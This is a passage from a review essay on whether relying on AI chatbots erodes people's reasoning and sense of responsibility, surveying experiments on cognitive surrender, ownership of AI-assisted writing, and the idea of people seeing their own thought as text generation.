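These labels describe how people think, but Shaw and Nave infer them from people's answers. The chatbot's wrong answer was one that people often reach by themselves, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone might work out an answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem and then see that the chatbot gives the same answer. Shaw and Nave would count her as surrendering, although she made the mistake on her own. Someone who ignores the chatbot and solves the puzzle counts as offloading,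 although she did all the thinking herself.

The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned the advice they got. It shows that wrong advice changed many answers, but not how much thought people gave the advice before accepting it.

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments directly. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they declined to answer, which the film experiments did record. The film questions also avoid the problem of tempting answers, since few people would think of a crocodile on a pirate ship unless something had suggested it. The two sets of experiments used different models and very different questions, but in both, people often adopted wrong answers and became more confident. This makes the basic pattern more believable than either set would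 alone.

### What gets people to check

Both teams found that people became more selective when they had a reason to be. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. People in this group who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its answers.

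Money and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice, however. They raised accuracy from 31% to 46% when the chatbot was wrong, but they raised unaided accuracy more, from 42% to 64%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without money and feedback, and by about 19 with them. The unaided figures are rough, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them raised accuracy.

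Most people who use a chatbot get neither payment nor prompt feedback. An alternative is to make them stop and think before they accept an answer. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. The students worked on 24 multiple-choice problems about logic, data and the credibility of claims, and always gave their own answer first. Two of the three groups then discussed each problem with ChatGPT, which recommended the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

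One of these groups also had to respond to three questions before finalising their answers: what their own reason for their answer was before relying on AI, which part of the AI's explanation was backed by evidence rather than just fluent, and what would make them reject the recommendation. This added about 18 seconds per problem.

Students who only talked to ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, while those who also answered the three questions accepted 39.7%. Final accuracy was 65.8% without AI, 72.4% with ChatGPT alone, and 75.1% with ChatGPT and the questions. But confidence was highest among students who used ChatGPT without the questions.

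The questions also seemed to change how students explained their results. After learning whether they had been right, students rated how much their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ren used these ratings to compute an index of self-serving attribution, which is higher when students credit themselves for right answers and blame the AI or the task for wrong ones. The index averaged 0.42 with ChatGPT alone and 0.21 with the questions.

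Both values are small for a seven-point scale. The clearest difference came after a mistake, when students who had not answered the questions attributed about half a point more to the AI than those who had. But the students were rating causes, so a student could say that the AI caused her mistake and still feel that she should have caught it, as Rosenbaum did.

Ren's published figures are not all consistent. ChatGPT gave wrong recommendations to the group without the questions about 34% of the time. Students in that group accepted 62.4% of these, so rejecting the rest could have added at most 13 percentage points to their accuracy. Their overall accuracy was 72.4%, so the other 60 points must have come from accepting right recommendations. Together with the 21 points of wrong recommendations they accepted, this means their final answers matched ChatGPT's at least 81% of the time, but the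 paper reports 59%. The mistake may affect only the 59% figure and not the main result, but the main result deserves less weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

A second experiment had a similar result. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course at an American university each drafted a short research proposal and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. By design, four were sound and four were flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and supported it with fictitious references. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

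In the main comparison, some of the 129 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Having to give reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not reliably differ, at 81% without reasons and 86% with them.

Judging suggestions separately did not seem to help by itself. Of the students who judged them one by one without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a group that could accept everything at once, as in many commercial products. Of those who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

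Students often gave thin reasons for their decisions. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Of the students who correctly rejected the made-up theory, 14 explicitly questioned whether it was true, while 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it. Those 18 might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their hypothesis.

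Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons mostly help students who already know enough to spot a mistake. That seems plausible, but they could not test it because they had not measured the students' prior knowledge. They also cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the decision.

In both experiments, asking students what would make them reject advice may also have warned them that some of it deserved rejection. But students in the writing experiment did not become more suspicious of the sound suggestions, so if the request was a warning, it also helped them direct their suspicion at the unsound ones.

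Participants in these newer studies mostly had a few cents at stake or were doing an ungraded class exercise, so it would be useful to know how people behave when they expect to answer for the result, as an author or a lawyer does. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people accepted fewer bad recommendations from automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy.

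### Was it a mistake to trust the AI?

Whether people delegate sensibly to an AI depends on what they have reason to expect from it, as with the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants could not have known that someone had picked the questions to make it fail. They never learned the model's name, and nobody told them which answers were right.

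In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong (she drives a blue Toyota Aygo) but most other details right. It was therefore reasonable to assume that a leading AI model would probably know the answer to a question about a film.

The results from Shaw and Nave's first experiment let us estimate how good a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. If it is right a proportion *p* of the time, and people use it as they did in that experiment, then:

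accuracy with access = 71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*)

This exceeds the 45.8% people scored unaided once *p* is above about 0.36, so even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could have raised people's scores on these puzzles. The students in Ren's study also did better with ChatGPT than without it, even though they accepted most of its wrong recommendations. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

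These experiments show that people who defer to AI have trouble noticing when it is wrong, though they don't show that deferring is a bad policy. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Even those who got feedback after every puzzle, and so could see that the advice was unreliable, followed 58% of the wrong answers they looked at.

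Noticing exceptions matters more when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, so there is little point in saying "I don't know". An error in a drug dose or a printed quotation is much worse than a blank, so a policy that is right on average can still be a poor one. Judging whether someone who defers for good reasons has also met her epistemic responsibility requires an account of when trust is justified.

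### An available answer or a fluent one?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. They compare people who could see an AI's answer with people who couldn't, or compare different ways of responding to one. A stranger's wrong guess on a slip of paper might also stop people from writing "I don't know". To find out how much the wording matters, researchers would have to give everyone the same answer, vary only its style, as Steyvers and colleagues did, and let people decline. Adding a group that used a search engine would also help. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only a claim about having an answer available.

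The sessions were also short, whereas the erosion thesis is about habits that wear away over months or years. If anything, the effect of the payments suggests that people could still be more cautious when they had a reason to be. The best evidence about longer periods comes from schoolwork.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a figure on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% for high-school students, and there was no detectable change for fifth-graders.

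The records do not show who used AI, so Rismanchian and colleagues had to infer it. Placement tests on the same platform support the inference. Students who took them unsupervised sped up on word problems, while supervised students did not. If students had just become faster at mathematics, the supervised ones should have sped up too.

Students may also have learned less. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, though the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

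Rismanchian and colleagues describe this pattern as a sign of cognitive surrender across a whole population. The pattern is consistent with many students skipping the work. But a student who pastes her homework into a chatbot may know that she can't solve the problem herself and just want to be finished. In records of study time, she looks the same as a student who read the chatbot's solution and believed she had understood it.

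## Do writers feel that AI-written text is theirs to answer for?

According to the erosion thesis, writers feel less answerable for a text when they feel less of what psychologists call psychological ownership, the sense that something is one's own, whatever the law says. Signing a text is a public act, separate from both feelings. A student who hands in a chatbot's solution under her own name may have both feelings or neither.

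In the survey *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one attorney reported high ownership of an AI pipeline for filing scanned documents, a job the attorney definitely could not have done without AI. The attorney reported low ownership of a legal memorandum that they definitely could have written alone. But a lawyer who files a memorandum is responsible for it regardless of how much ownership they feel. For a postdoctoral researcher in the survey, being responsible for work went with feeling less attached to it. The researcher felt little ownership of a conference website and explained that building it "was a responsibility", whereas their other task was a matter of personal interest.

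### The AI ghostwriter effect

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) has strongly influenced research on this question. In July 2022, the researchers had 30 people each produce four postcards to a friend, as if from a trip to New York, and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard unaided, edited up to 30 words of one drafted by GPT-3, chose one from three drafts, and accepted one unchanged. The upload form had a blank field for the author.

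Participants then marked, on a line running from "me" to "AI", to whom each text should belong. They mostly assigned the AI-written postcards to the AI, and being able to edit or choose made no reliable difference. Yet for each kind of AI-written postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author field, and most gave only their own names. Draxler and colleagues use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for people not considering AI-generated text their own but also not publicly naming the AI as its author. For half of the participants, the researchers had trained the model further on the person's own writing. The other half only believed the model had been trained on theirs. Ownership did not detectably differ between the two groups.

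People also use human ghostwriters without naming them, so a second experiment compared them with AI. In December 2022, 96 people each received one postcard supposedly written by an AI and one supposedly written by a person called Sasha, although GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants picked the authors from a list. 71 named the AI for its postcard, and 79 named Sasha for the other. They also felt slightly less ownership of Sasha's text than of the AI's, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

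Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit a human ghostwriter more readily than an AI. They report a very large test statistic for this, 31.92, but it does not fit their counts. The test they name, McNemar's, uses only the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other:

statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number who credited only Sasha and *c* is the number who credited only the AI. The totals are 79 and 71, so *b* − *c* is 8 and the statistic cannot exceed 8. The difference may be real, but it is small and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

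The results differed much more between the two experiments. In one, fewer than a quarter of people named the AI when given a blank field. In the other, about three-quarters did when the AI was on a list. Other things had changed too, including the release of ChatGPT a few weeks before the second experiment. Still, many people may put their own name in a box marked "author" out of habit, without deciding to conceal anything.

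Some participants had reasons for not mentioning the AI. One thought readers would be offended that the sender had not bothered to write. Seventeen of the first 30 thought disclosure should not be mandatory, and one of these added that the user should review the text before sending it. That condition is about as close as the study comes to the question of whether writers feel answerable for the text. Nobody asked participants whether they would defend what the postcards said, and a postcard about an imaginary trip contains little to defend.

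The ownership question is also ambiguous, because "should belong" can refer to what is fair as well as to what a person feels. A human ghostwriter can have a fair claim to a text, and one participant described ghostwritten text as the ghostwriter's intellectual property. This might explain why people felt less ownership when they thought Sasha had written the text. Feelings of ownership were also only weakly related to whom people named as an author. In the second experiment, the correlation between feeling that the text belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was 0.24.

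### What makes a text feel like one's own

Most people who write with AI do more than accept a finished text. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an assistant that offered one sentence at a time, only on request. Their 176 participants wrote three texts of at least 200 words each: a business email without AI, a project proposal with the assistant, and a cover letter with a version of the assistant presented as Emma, a style and tone coach.

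On a seven-point scale, writers' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Roughly 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the AI. Because each kind of help was paired with a different kind of document, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of the task. But writers felt less ownership of the cover letter than of the email about software, even though a cover letter is about its writer and would be expected to feel more personal.

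Half of the participants also supplied a sample of their own writing, which the assistant used to imitate their style. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised ownership by 0.43 points, averaged over all three tasks, including the email, which everyone wrote without help. In their more detailed model, the difference is about 0.10 for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter. Only the cover letter difference is statistically reliable, so imitating the writer's style seems to have raised ownership a good deal for that task, but it is unclear whether it did for the proposal.

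Writers whose style the assistant imitated took about five percentage points more of their text from it, yet they felt that the writing was more their own. Feelings of ownership are therefore not a reliable measure of how much someone contributed.

The effort writers put in also affects their sense of ownership. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) found that people felt more ownership of the result when they were made to write longer instructions to the AI. The number of words people wrote correlated with their sense of ownership at 0.72.

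Who writes first may also matter. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, interviewed 15 people who had used an AI tool to answer posts from online mental health communities. The tool could draft a reply or suggest changes to one the user had written. Some of those who began with the AI's draft felt like proofreaders. One said it might have been better to write something first and let the tool clean it up. Another participant had found this order worked well, and described the collaboration as about half and half.

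Kim and colleagues suggest that the order of the contributions matters more than their proportions. This is plausible and fits the postcard experiment, where changing 30 words of the AI's draft did little to increase writers' sense of ownership. But the evidence is a few people's accounts of a session in which they used both features. Someone who writes first usually also writes more, so an experiment to test the idea would have to vary the order while holding the amount of AI text fixed.

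These findings make more sense if ownership has several parts. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 creative writers for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* and distinguished ownership based on style, ideas and effort. AI that imitates a writer's style would strengthen her ownership of the style, writing before using AI would keep the ideas hers, and writing long prompts would add effort. None of these kinds of ownership has much to do with accuracy, so a writer can feel all three over a false sentence.

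### Confidence and trust during writing

The studies so far measured ownership after people had finished writing. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people while they wrote. They had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own (self-efficacy) and how much they trusted the model to help.

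With each exchange, self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points and trust rose by 0.111. People sent between four and five prompts on average, so the typical change over a session was about half a point. Self-efficacy stayed fairly steady for 171 of the 302 people, but 83 ended at least two points below where they started, and only 12 ended at least two points above. This comparison is a little unfair because people typically started at about 6 on a scale that stops at 7, so few could rise by two points.

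People whose self-efficacy fell felt less authorship of their essays and less control over the writing than people whose self-efficacy held steady. Their essays contained more of the AI's wording and ideas, and they more often asked the AI to edit their text directly. Another 33 people's self-efficacy fell and then recovered, and they asked for feedback more often than those whose self-efficacy never recovered.

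Writers chose whether to ask for feedback or edits, and some may have asked for edits because they were already struggling. The results therefore don't show that asking for feedback protects a writer's confidence or that asking for edits damages it. Feeling less like the author is also a reasonable response to having copied more of the text. In that case, the lower rating is accurate, and it would be more worrying if people had copied a lot without noticing any difference.

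The rise in trust is more directly relevant to whether people check AI text. Park and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that because essays have no single right answer, people treated each fluent reply as a success and trusted the model more as the successes added up. This explanation would fit the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students who never saw the correct answers did not learn to discount a bad adviser. However, people whose trust increased did not differ detectably from the others in how much they copied or how much they felt like authors.

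### From owning a text to answering for it

It would be useful to know whether felt answerability falls along with ownership, but the usual measures make this hard to find out. *Beyond prompt engineering* (2026), a study of students who composed music with AI, even includes accountability as one dimension of ownership. The same word covers different questions in different studies:

| Study | What its ownership score measures |
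|---|---|
| Draxler and colleagues | to whom the text should belong |
| Park and colleagues | how much the person feels like the author |
| Zhang and colleagues | the average of felt ownership, felt responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection |
| *Beyond prompt engineering* | identity, belongingness and accountability |

Zhang and colleagues asked people how responsible they felt for their text, but they report only the average of that rating and three others. That average fell by 1.03 points for the proposal. It is quite possible that felt responsibility did not change and the other three ratings fell by an average of about 1.4 points. So the published results do not show whether writers felt less responsible.

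Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) separate these relations more carefully in *Owning what one did not make*, a conceptual analysis with no new data. They distinguish ownership from the sense of agency, the experience of being the source of one's actions and their effects. They also distinguish a user's feeling of being answerable from other people's judgments of her, and both from her actual duties.

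One of their examples is a manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted. The secretary chose the words, but the manager is still responsible for sending it. Similarly, someone who selects, approves or publishes an AI-written text may owe others an explanation of it, even if it doesn't really feel like their own. On this view, a weak sense of ownership doesn't excuse failing to check the text.

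Hong and colleagues also discuss public claims to authorship, suggesting that a person who directed and revised an AI's draft may deserve to be called its editor but not its sole creator. They call the mismatch between a title such as "sole creator" and the grounds for it an "authorship legitimation deficit". They predict that people who accept the relevant standards will refuse or qualify a title that overstates their role, provided they lose little by doing so. The postcard experiments show that people often keep an authorship claim despite feeling little ownership, but they do not directly test this prediction, because nobody established what standards the participants accepted.

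Hong and colleagues' prediction about felt answerability is more relevant to the erosion thesis. They expect people who feel less in control of creative decisions to feel less obliged to explain and stand behind the result, even when their knowledge, duties and authority to release it are the same. The link should be stronger for people who see the AI as having intentions, because the AI then seems to be another source of the choices in the text.

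To support their claim, Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ciardo and colleagues, in which people who attributed intentions to a robot felt less agency in a task they shared with it. The experiment did not involve writing, and it concerned people's sense of agency rather than whether they felt answerable. Hong and colleagues describe their claim as a hypothesis and say that finding no association, or the opposite one, would count against it.

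Their hypothesis also differs from the erosion thesis because it links answerability to the sense of agency rather than to ownership. People can feel one without the other. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), keeping control over the decisions in an AI-supported professional analysis did not preserve people's sense of ownership. If Hong and colleagues are right, people in that position might feel fully answerable for an analysis that does not feel like theirs.

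*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), a randomised study, did find that ownership and responsibility fall together. Its 300 participants read about a legal decision in which AI had low, moderate or high involvement. Between the low and high versions, average ownership fell from 5.66 to 3.88 out of 7, and the responsibility that readers assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87. But the versions also differed in how much authority the human had and how much the human intervened. Someone with less authority over a decision may really be less responsible for it, so the lower ratings could have been reasonable. A test of whether ownership and responsibility fall together for writers would have to keep human authority the same and ask people about texts they had produced themselves.

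### Do writers check less when a text feels less like theirs?

*Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that people who feel that a text is the AI's will feel less control over it and so check it less for errors. No study appears to have shown this, and none of the writing experiments above counted how many claims people checked or how many false ones they let through.

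Zhang and colleagues found that people made only about half as many edits when they had AI help, but they counted every insertion as well as deletions and replacements. Someone who accepts a ready-made sentence has less to type, so the count would fall even if she read that sentence carefully. The researchers also didn't plant any errors for participants to find.

There is better evidence that ownership can affect other kinds of behaviour. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them, and that people with a stronger sense of ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals. But pursuing a goal is quite different from verifying a quotation. People might neglect a goal because they don't care about it, but they can care a great deal about the accuracy of a report they take no pride in.

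Checking AI text might also lead writers to feel ownership of it, rather than result from that feeling. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (2026), students who described keeping a sense of ownership also described evaluating the AI's output, revising it in their own voice and being able to explain the finished work. Evaluating a text closely is one way of getting to know it, and Hong and colleagues list intimate knowledge as one source of ownership. A survey that found more ownership among careful writers could not show which of these explanations is correct.

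A strong sense of ownership did not stop Rosenbaum from missing false quotations, and it could even make writers less careful. A writer who recognises her own style in a sentence may assume she knows where its content came from. She may be unable to correct this assumption from memory, since *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember what they created with and without AI. An assistant that imitates a writer's style might therefore strengthen her sense of ownership while making her less suspicious of the text.

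People seem more likely to check a text when they expect to give reasons for their decisions than when they feel the text is theirs. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to justify each decision accepted fewer flawed suggestions, although nothing in the procedure tried to make the suggestions feel more like their own. But a request for reasons comes from outside, and it may work without changing what anyone feels.

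To find out, researchers could give writers the same factual claims, some of them false, and vary only whether the wording imitates each writer's style. They would then ask writers separately whether the text feels like their own and whether they feel answerable for it, and record which claims they looked up. Writers who received the imitated style should catch more of the false claims if ownership makes people careful, and fewer if a familiar voice makes them less suspicious.

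## Are people coming to see human thought as text generation?

Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) describes an essay in which Arturo Nereu compares the way he remembers books with the way a language model works, though he doesn't quite conclude that people are language models. Nereu read more than 300 books in five years but can recall hardly any of them clearly, and he once got halfway through a book before realising he had already read it. What he has read still shapes his decisions, but he can't tell which idea came from which book.

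A comparison of human thought to text generation may be accurate, just a manner of speaking, or a sign of the bias that Capraro calls LLMorphism. The erosion thesis holds only if the belief that humans think like language models becomes common and changes how people hold one another responsible.

### The reverse inference

People who treat a chatbot's fluent language as a sign of a mind are anthropomorphising it. Capraro thinks the resemblance to human language can also lead people to the reverse inference, that if models speak like us, perhaps we think like models. He accepts that models and people produce similar language, but he objects to the inference because quite different processes can produce the same sentence.

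The inference also needs a premise that Capraro does not spell out, which is that models merely predict the next word. Resemblance is symmetrical, so an observer who thinks models and people think alike will use the one she believes she already understands to interpret the other. If she is sure that people have reasons and intentions, she will credit models with them too, which is anthropomorphism. LLMorphism of the worrying kind starts instead from a low opinion of models, which she then extends to people. Someone who has often heard that chatbots are "just autocomplete", and who sees one write as well as she does, may be especially likely to draw the inference.

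Capraro describes two ways the belief could spread. One is by analogy. When two systems seem alike in one respect, people match up their parts and assume they share other features. Most thought becomes visible to others through language, so a comparison that starts with sentences may extend to memory, creativity and judgment.

People have long described the mind in terms of the technology around them, from hydraulics to computers, and language models now supply words such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination". This borrowed vocabulary is weak evidence that people see human thought as text generation. People talk about letting off steam without believing that the mind works like a steam engine. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) argues that people take on models' ways of using language by interacting with them, and compares this with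 what people take from religious books. A person could pick up phrases this way without adopting any theory of how minds work.

When computers became better than people at chess, people could decide that chess had never been what defined human intelligence. They could decide the same about producing fluent text, but the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* predicts that this adjustment will be much harder.

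### Neighbouring ideas

Psychologists and philosophers already have names for several similar views. In 1948, the psychologist R. H. Waters introduced the term "mechanomorphism" for interpreting human behaviour in terms of machines. Capraro treats LLMorphism as one form of mechanomorphism.

| Idea | What it involves | How LLMorphism differs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | crediting a machine, animal or object with a human mind | it credits people with a machine's features |
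| Computationalism | the theory that thinking is information processing, classically by formal rules | it concerns fluent text rather than rules |
| Predictive processing | the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors | it leaves out the body and action |
| Dehumanisation | denying that some people are fully human | it needs no hostility and can include oneself |
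| Objectification | treating a person as a tool | it is a view of people, not a way of treating them |

The view that human thought is text generation is easy to confuse with computationalism, because a language model is a computer program. But someone can believe that the brain is a kind of computer and still deny that it runs anything like a language model.

### How much of the comparison is true?

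Capraro grants that people, like models, predict, imitate, generalise and recombine what they have learned. In his view, the bias begins when someone treats these partial similarities as a general account of human thought.

There is good evidence that people and language models differ. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study of sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggests that models organise the meaning of such sentences quite differently from people.

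Even the similarity between people's answers and language models' can depend on how the questions are worded. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The rewording significantly reduced the match between people's ratings and the models', and the size of the drop varied by model. Matching answers to one set of questions are therefore weak evidence that people and models judge in the same way.

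Other researchers think the resemblance is more than superficial. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, notes that the linguist Noam Chomsky thought science might never explain how people find fitting words for each new situation. Language models demonstrate at least one way to do it. Sripada concedes that this would not by itself explain how people do it, but he thinks people and models have probably converged on some of the same principles. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the assumption that models differ from people, but it also finds striking similarities.

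*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing. It credits them with multistep reasoning and substantial understanding in limited domains, but notes that they lack bodies and do not learn continuously as people do.

The comparison between human thought and text generation is very probably wrong as a general account of thought, since even researchers who like it insist on large differences. But parts of it may be right, and someone can believe those parts for good reasons. This makes LLMorphism hard to measure, because Capraro defines it as a biased belief, and a questionnaire can record what people believe more easily than why they believe it. Sripada, for example, might well score above average without being biased.

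### Agency-thinning and the compatibilist reply

Capraro suggests several ways LLMorphism could do harm. Employers might see workers as replaceable sources of documents, and doctors might attend too much to what patients say and too little to how they look. LLMorphism might also reinforce epistemia. The effect most relevant to responsibility is what he calls agency-thinning.

Two accounts could explain why an author printed a false quotation. The ordinary one is that she knew her software invented quotations, had promised her readers accuracy, and didn't open the book she was citing. This raises questions about what she intended, whether she was negligent and what she now owes her readers. The other is that her brain, after months of reading and with a deadline approaching, generated a plausible sentence. Both could be true, but the second leaves little to ask her except which inputs to change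 next time. Capraro worries that people who get used to the second kind of account will stop asking the questions raised by the first, which blame, apology and repair depend on.

He does not claim that a mechanical explanation of behaviour rules out responsibility, and many philosophers think it does not. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely and responsibly even if earlier causes determine everything they do. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential version, in which people are responsible when the process behind their action can respond to reasons, whatever that process consists of. If the author would have checked the quotation after an editor told her it looked wrong, she has the capacity that responsibility requires, whether or not her brain works by prediction.

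If compatibilists are right, anyone who reasons from "her brain generated it" to "she is not to blame" has made a mistake. This doesn't refute Capraro, who predicts that people will reason this way but doesn't endorse it. But there is some reason to hope the mistake will be uncommon. In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) cite research suggesting that compatibilist views are more widespread among the public than philosophers and psychologists had assumed.

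The compatibilist reply fails for someone who believes that language models produce plausible wording without ever responding to reasons, and that people do the same. She is denying that people reason, not explaining reasoning mechanically, and a compatibilist would agree that creatures who never respond to reasons are not responsible for anything. Someone who thinks that models do respond to reasons can call herself a language model without giving up any responsibility. The effect of LLMorphism on blame should therefore depend on what people think models can do.

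People currently seem to think models can do quite a lot. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) found that 529 people rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. They rated its capacity to feel below that of everything else except robots.

### Who acts and who answers in research prose

Published writing is one place to check whether talk of generation and output is pushing out talk of reasons and duties. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 publications about generative AI in higher education from November 2022 to August 2026. A program found each mention of an actor, such as AI or students, and recorded certain kinds of verb within the next six words.

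| Actor | Acts | Knows, judges or verifies | Is responsible | All recorded verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 352 | 29 | 0 | 447 |
| Students | 222 | 84 | 3 | 354 |
| Educators | 46 | 19 | 0 | 81 |
| Institutions | 55 | 14 | 1 | 91 |
| Providers and developers | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

These abstracts attributed most of the acting to AI and more of the knowing and checking to students. No recorded verb made AI responsible for anything, but this is less striking given that only four of the 532 verbs for people and organisations concerned responsibility. The only sentence that explicitly linked AI with accountability denied that AI is accountable.

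Poudyal also examined 166 statements of obligation. Most applied to institutions, policies or educators, six to students, and two to companies that provide or develop AI. Another 33 didn't specify who was obligated. The phrase "responsible use" appeared 66 times, usually without any indication of who was responsible for what.

Poudyal explains the pattern by distinguishing four things a sentence can attribute to its subject. In "the software checked the quotation", the software has grammatical activation because it is the subject of an active verb. It has functional agency if its actions have effects. Epistemic authority is a justified capacity to judge and endorse a claim, and normative accountability is an obligation to justify the claim and bear the consequences. The abstracts often attributed the first two to AI but never accountability. Rosenbaum similarly wrote that the AI "fixed" quotations,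 but he took the blame himself.

None of this measures LLMorphism, because Poudyal did not count how often writers described people as producing output. Poudyal also did not compare the results with older education research, and academics left people out of their sentences long before ChatGPT. One person did all the coding, and the selection favoured abstracts that discussed agency or responsibility.

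The study does give one reason to take seriously the possibility that vocabulary could lead people to see human thought as text generation. If writers began to describe people in the language they now use for models, they would be describing people as doing a great deal without being responsible for any of it.

### Evidence from nearby experiments

Capraro presents all the social effects as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what it does. No direct test appears to have followed his paper, which came out in May 2026. Several earlier experiments examined how contact with AI affects people's view of themselves or others.

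In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about agency (the ability to act) and experience (the ability to feel) before and after they read a language model's responses. Afterwards, people rated both abilities as less uniquely human but rated their own higher. The rise in self-ratings is the opposite of what agency-thinning would predict, and thinking that a machine shares an ability does not reduce that ability in people.

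Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found an effect closer to the one Capraro fears. In their first study, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind and were slightly more willing to support poor treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those who saw parkour.

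Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. When a robot seems emotional, people take it into account when judging humans, and because it still seems to have less of a mind than a person, it lowers those judgments. Their second study, with 451 people, supports this account. The dancing robot again made people seem less human, but when the robot was described as having superhuman senses such as X-ray vision, dancing made them seem more human. Perhaps participants then saw the robot as too different to compare with themselves.

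These results show that a machine can change how people see one another, at least for a few minutes. But Capraro's argument depends on fluent language, and in a later study the effect came from apparent emotional ability, not cognitive ability. A chatbot that can do things no person can might even make people seem more human by contrast.

In Stone's experiment, participants read a news story that described language models with either humanlike or computational metaphors, and the choice of metaphor had no effect on how much mind they attributed to the models. This is only indirect evidence about whether vocabulary changes how people view people, because the experiment measured views of models, but it suggests that a few metaphors in one story have little effect.

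People may also feel less responsible because they attribute too much agency to machines. In *Rethinking personhood and agency*, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) review evidence that when people see more agency in an AI system, they feel less agency themselves, even if their actual control is unchanged. They also tend to shift responsibility to the system. This effect would come from anthropomorphism, but researchers could easily mistake it for agency-thinning if they did not measure both.

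### What happened when people read that free will is an illusion

Psychologists have tested for years whether a less flattering picture of human beings changes how people behave. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some participants a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and gave others a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. In a second experiment, participants read and thought about a series of statements instead. In both experiments, those who read the arguments against free will believed in free will less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

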